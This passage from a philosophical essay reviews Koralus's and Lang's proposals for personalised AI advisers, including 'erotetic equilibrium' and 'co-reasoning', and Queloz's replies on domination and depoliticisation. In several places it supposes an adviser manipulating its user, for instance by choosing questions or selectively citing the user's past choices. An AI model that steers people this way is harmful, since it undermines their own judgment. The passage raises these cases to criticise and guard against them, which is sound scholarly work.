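Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle, so those who refuse AI help may become ineffective, while those who accept it may end up living by a kind of "autocomplete for life". Sunstein had argued in an earlier book that nudging is inevitable because every choice has to come in some form. An employer, for example, must either enrol staff in a pension by default, leave them out by default, or force them to choose. Koralus answers that a choice can have a form that nobody designed to steer people, just as many old towns have a layout that nobody planned. He adds that personalised nudges are hard to hold to account because people who each receive a different one can't compare notes about what the system is doing to them.

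Koralus's alternative is an adviser that acts like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that the student has faced the main questions on a subject. A beginner may never find out what the tutor thinks. If a question changes the student's mind, the new view is her own, even though the question came from someone else. Koralus explains this with the idea of "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium when the person would keep it whichever questions she took up from an appropriate range.

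For example, a man in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would order the same if he thought about it for an hour. A banner showing today's most popular dishes makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders one of those instead. Every option is still available to him, but he chooses a meal he wouldn't choose on reflection.

Koralus's approach deals better with an adviser that can argue both ways than either account of manipulation does. If the pharmacist would change her mind on hearing the case for staying, her view is not in equilibrium, and a good adviser would keep going until it was. Koralus accepts that she might still reach a different view from someone else who had faced the same questions.

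Koralus recognises that an adviser can still manipulate someone by asking questions. A sophist can ask them too, and a superintelligence could probably lead someone almost anywhere by choosing which question comes next. Koralus therefore requires that the adviser also be seeking the truth, and wants users to control their own systems. He admits that nobody can finally settle which questions are appropriate. An hour of questions before every purchase would be unbearable, so his proposal seems best suited to decisions like the pharmacist's, which people make a few times in their lives.

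### Whose adviser is it?

Personalised advisers are supposed to help each person according to her own values. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks whether, when a person changes, the adviser should follow the values she holds at the moment or hold her to a steadier reference point. He recommends "co-reasoning", in which the adviser confronts the user with gaps between what she says she values, what she hopes to value and what she does, while she takes part in the deliberation and the decision.

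Matthieu Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), drawing on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought liberal societies should prioritize preventing the worst evils over pursuing the greatest goods. Queloz is concerned with manipulation under unequal power. Two parties can take equal turns in a conversation even when one has far more power. If the pharmacist says she no longer cares about pharmacy, the adviser can answer, in Queloz's example, that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and she may find this hard to resist.

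In his response, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang agrees, but thinks overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist. If 30 of her closest friends and relatives reported the same pattern, or she found it in her own diaries, she would be right to take it seriously.

The comparison makes the adviser look a little better than it should. Thirty friends don't share an owner, and she can read her whole diary, whereas the adviser chooses which occasions to mention. Her past record is also weak evidence that she hasn't changed her mind, since the first choices anyone makes after changing her mind, even after fifteen years, will look like outliers.

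Lang responds to the worry about outside control by arguing that a properly personalised adviser would take in information only from its user, so third parties could not influence it. He calls verifying this a tricky problem and leaves it open. He also concedes that the adviser needs some commitments from outside, including rules of logic and a theory of how people's values change. The rules of logic are harmless enough, but the theory of value change would determine whether the adviser treats the pharmacist's restlessness as growth or as a passing mood, so whoever supplies that theory has considerable influence over people in her position.

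Queloz proposes three political constraints on personalised advisers. Preventing domination should take priority, the public should be able to contest the norms the advisers use, and the advisers should recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised. Lang largely accepts the first two, with reservations about democratic control. He resists the third because, he argues, an adviser that pushed political beliefs on its user would no longer be personalised.

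The third constraint reflects Queloz's concern that personal advice turns political problems into private ones. Perhaps the pharmacist was bored and exhausted because the government had cut what it pays small pharmacies and she could no longer afford an assistant. Her adviser treated this as a mismatch between her and her job. If it gave thousands of pharmacists the same advice, each of them might be happier, but many towns would have no pharmacy. Lang replies that a politically minded user would get politically minded advice. That is probably true, but a pharmacist who had never seen her tiredness as political would need someone else to suggest it.
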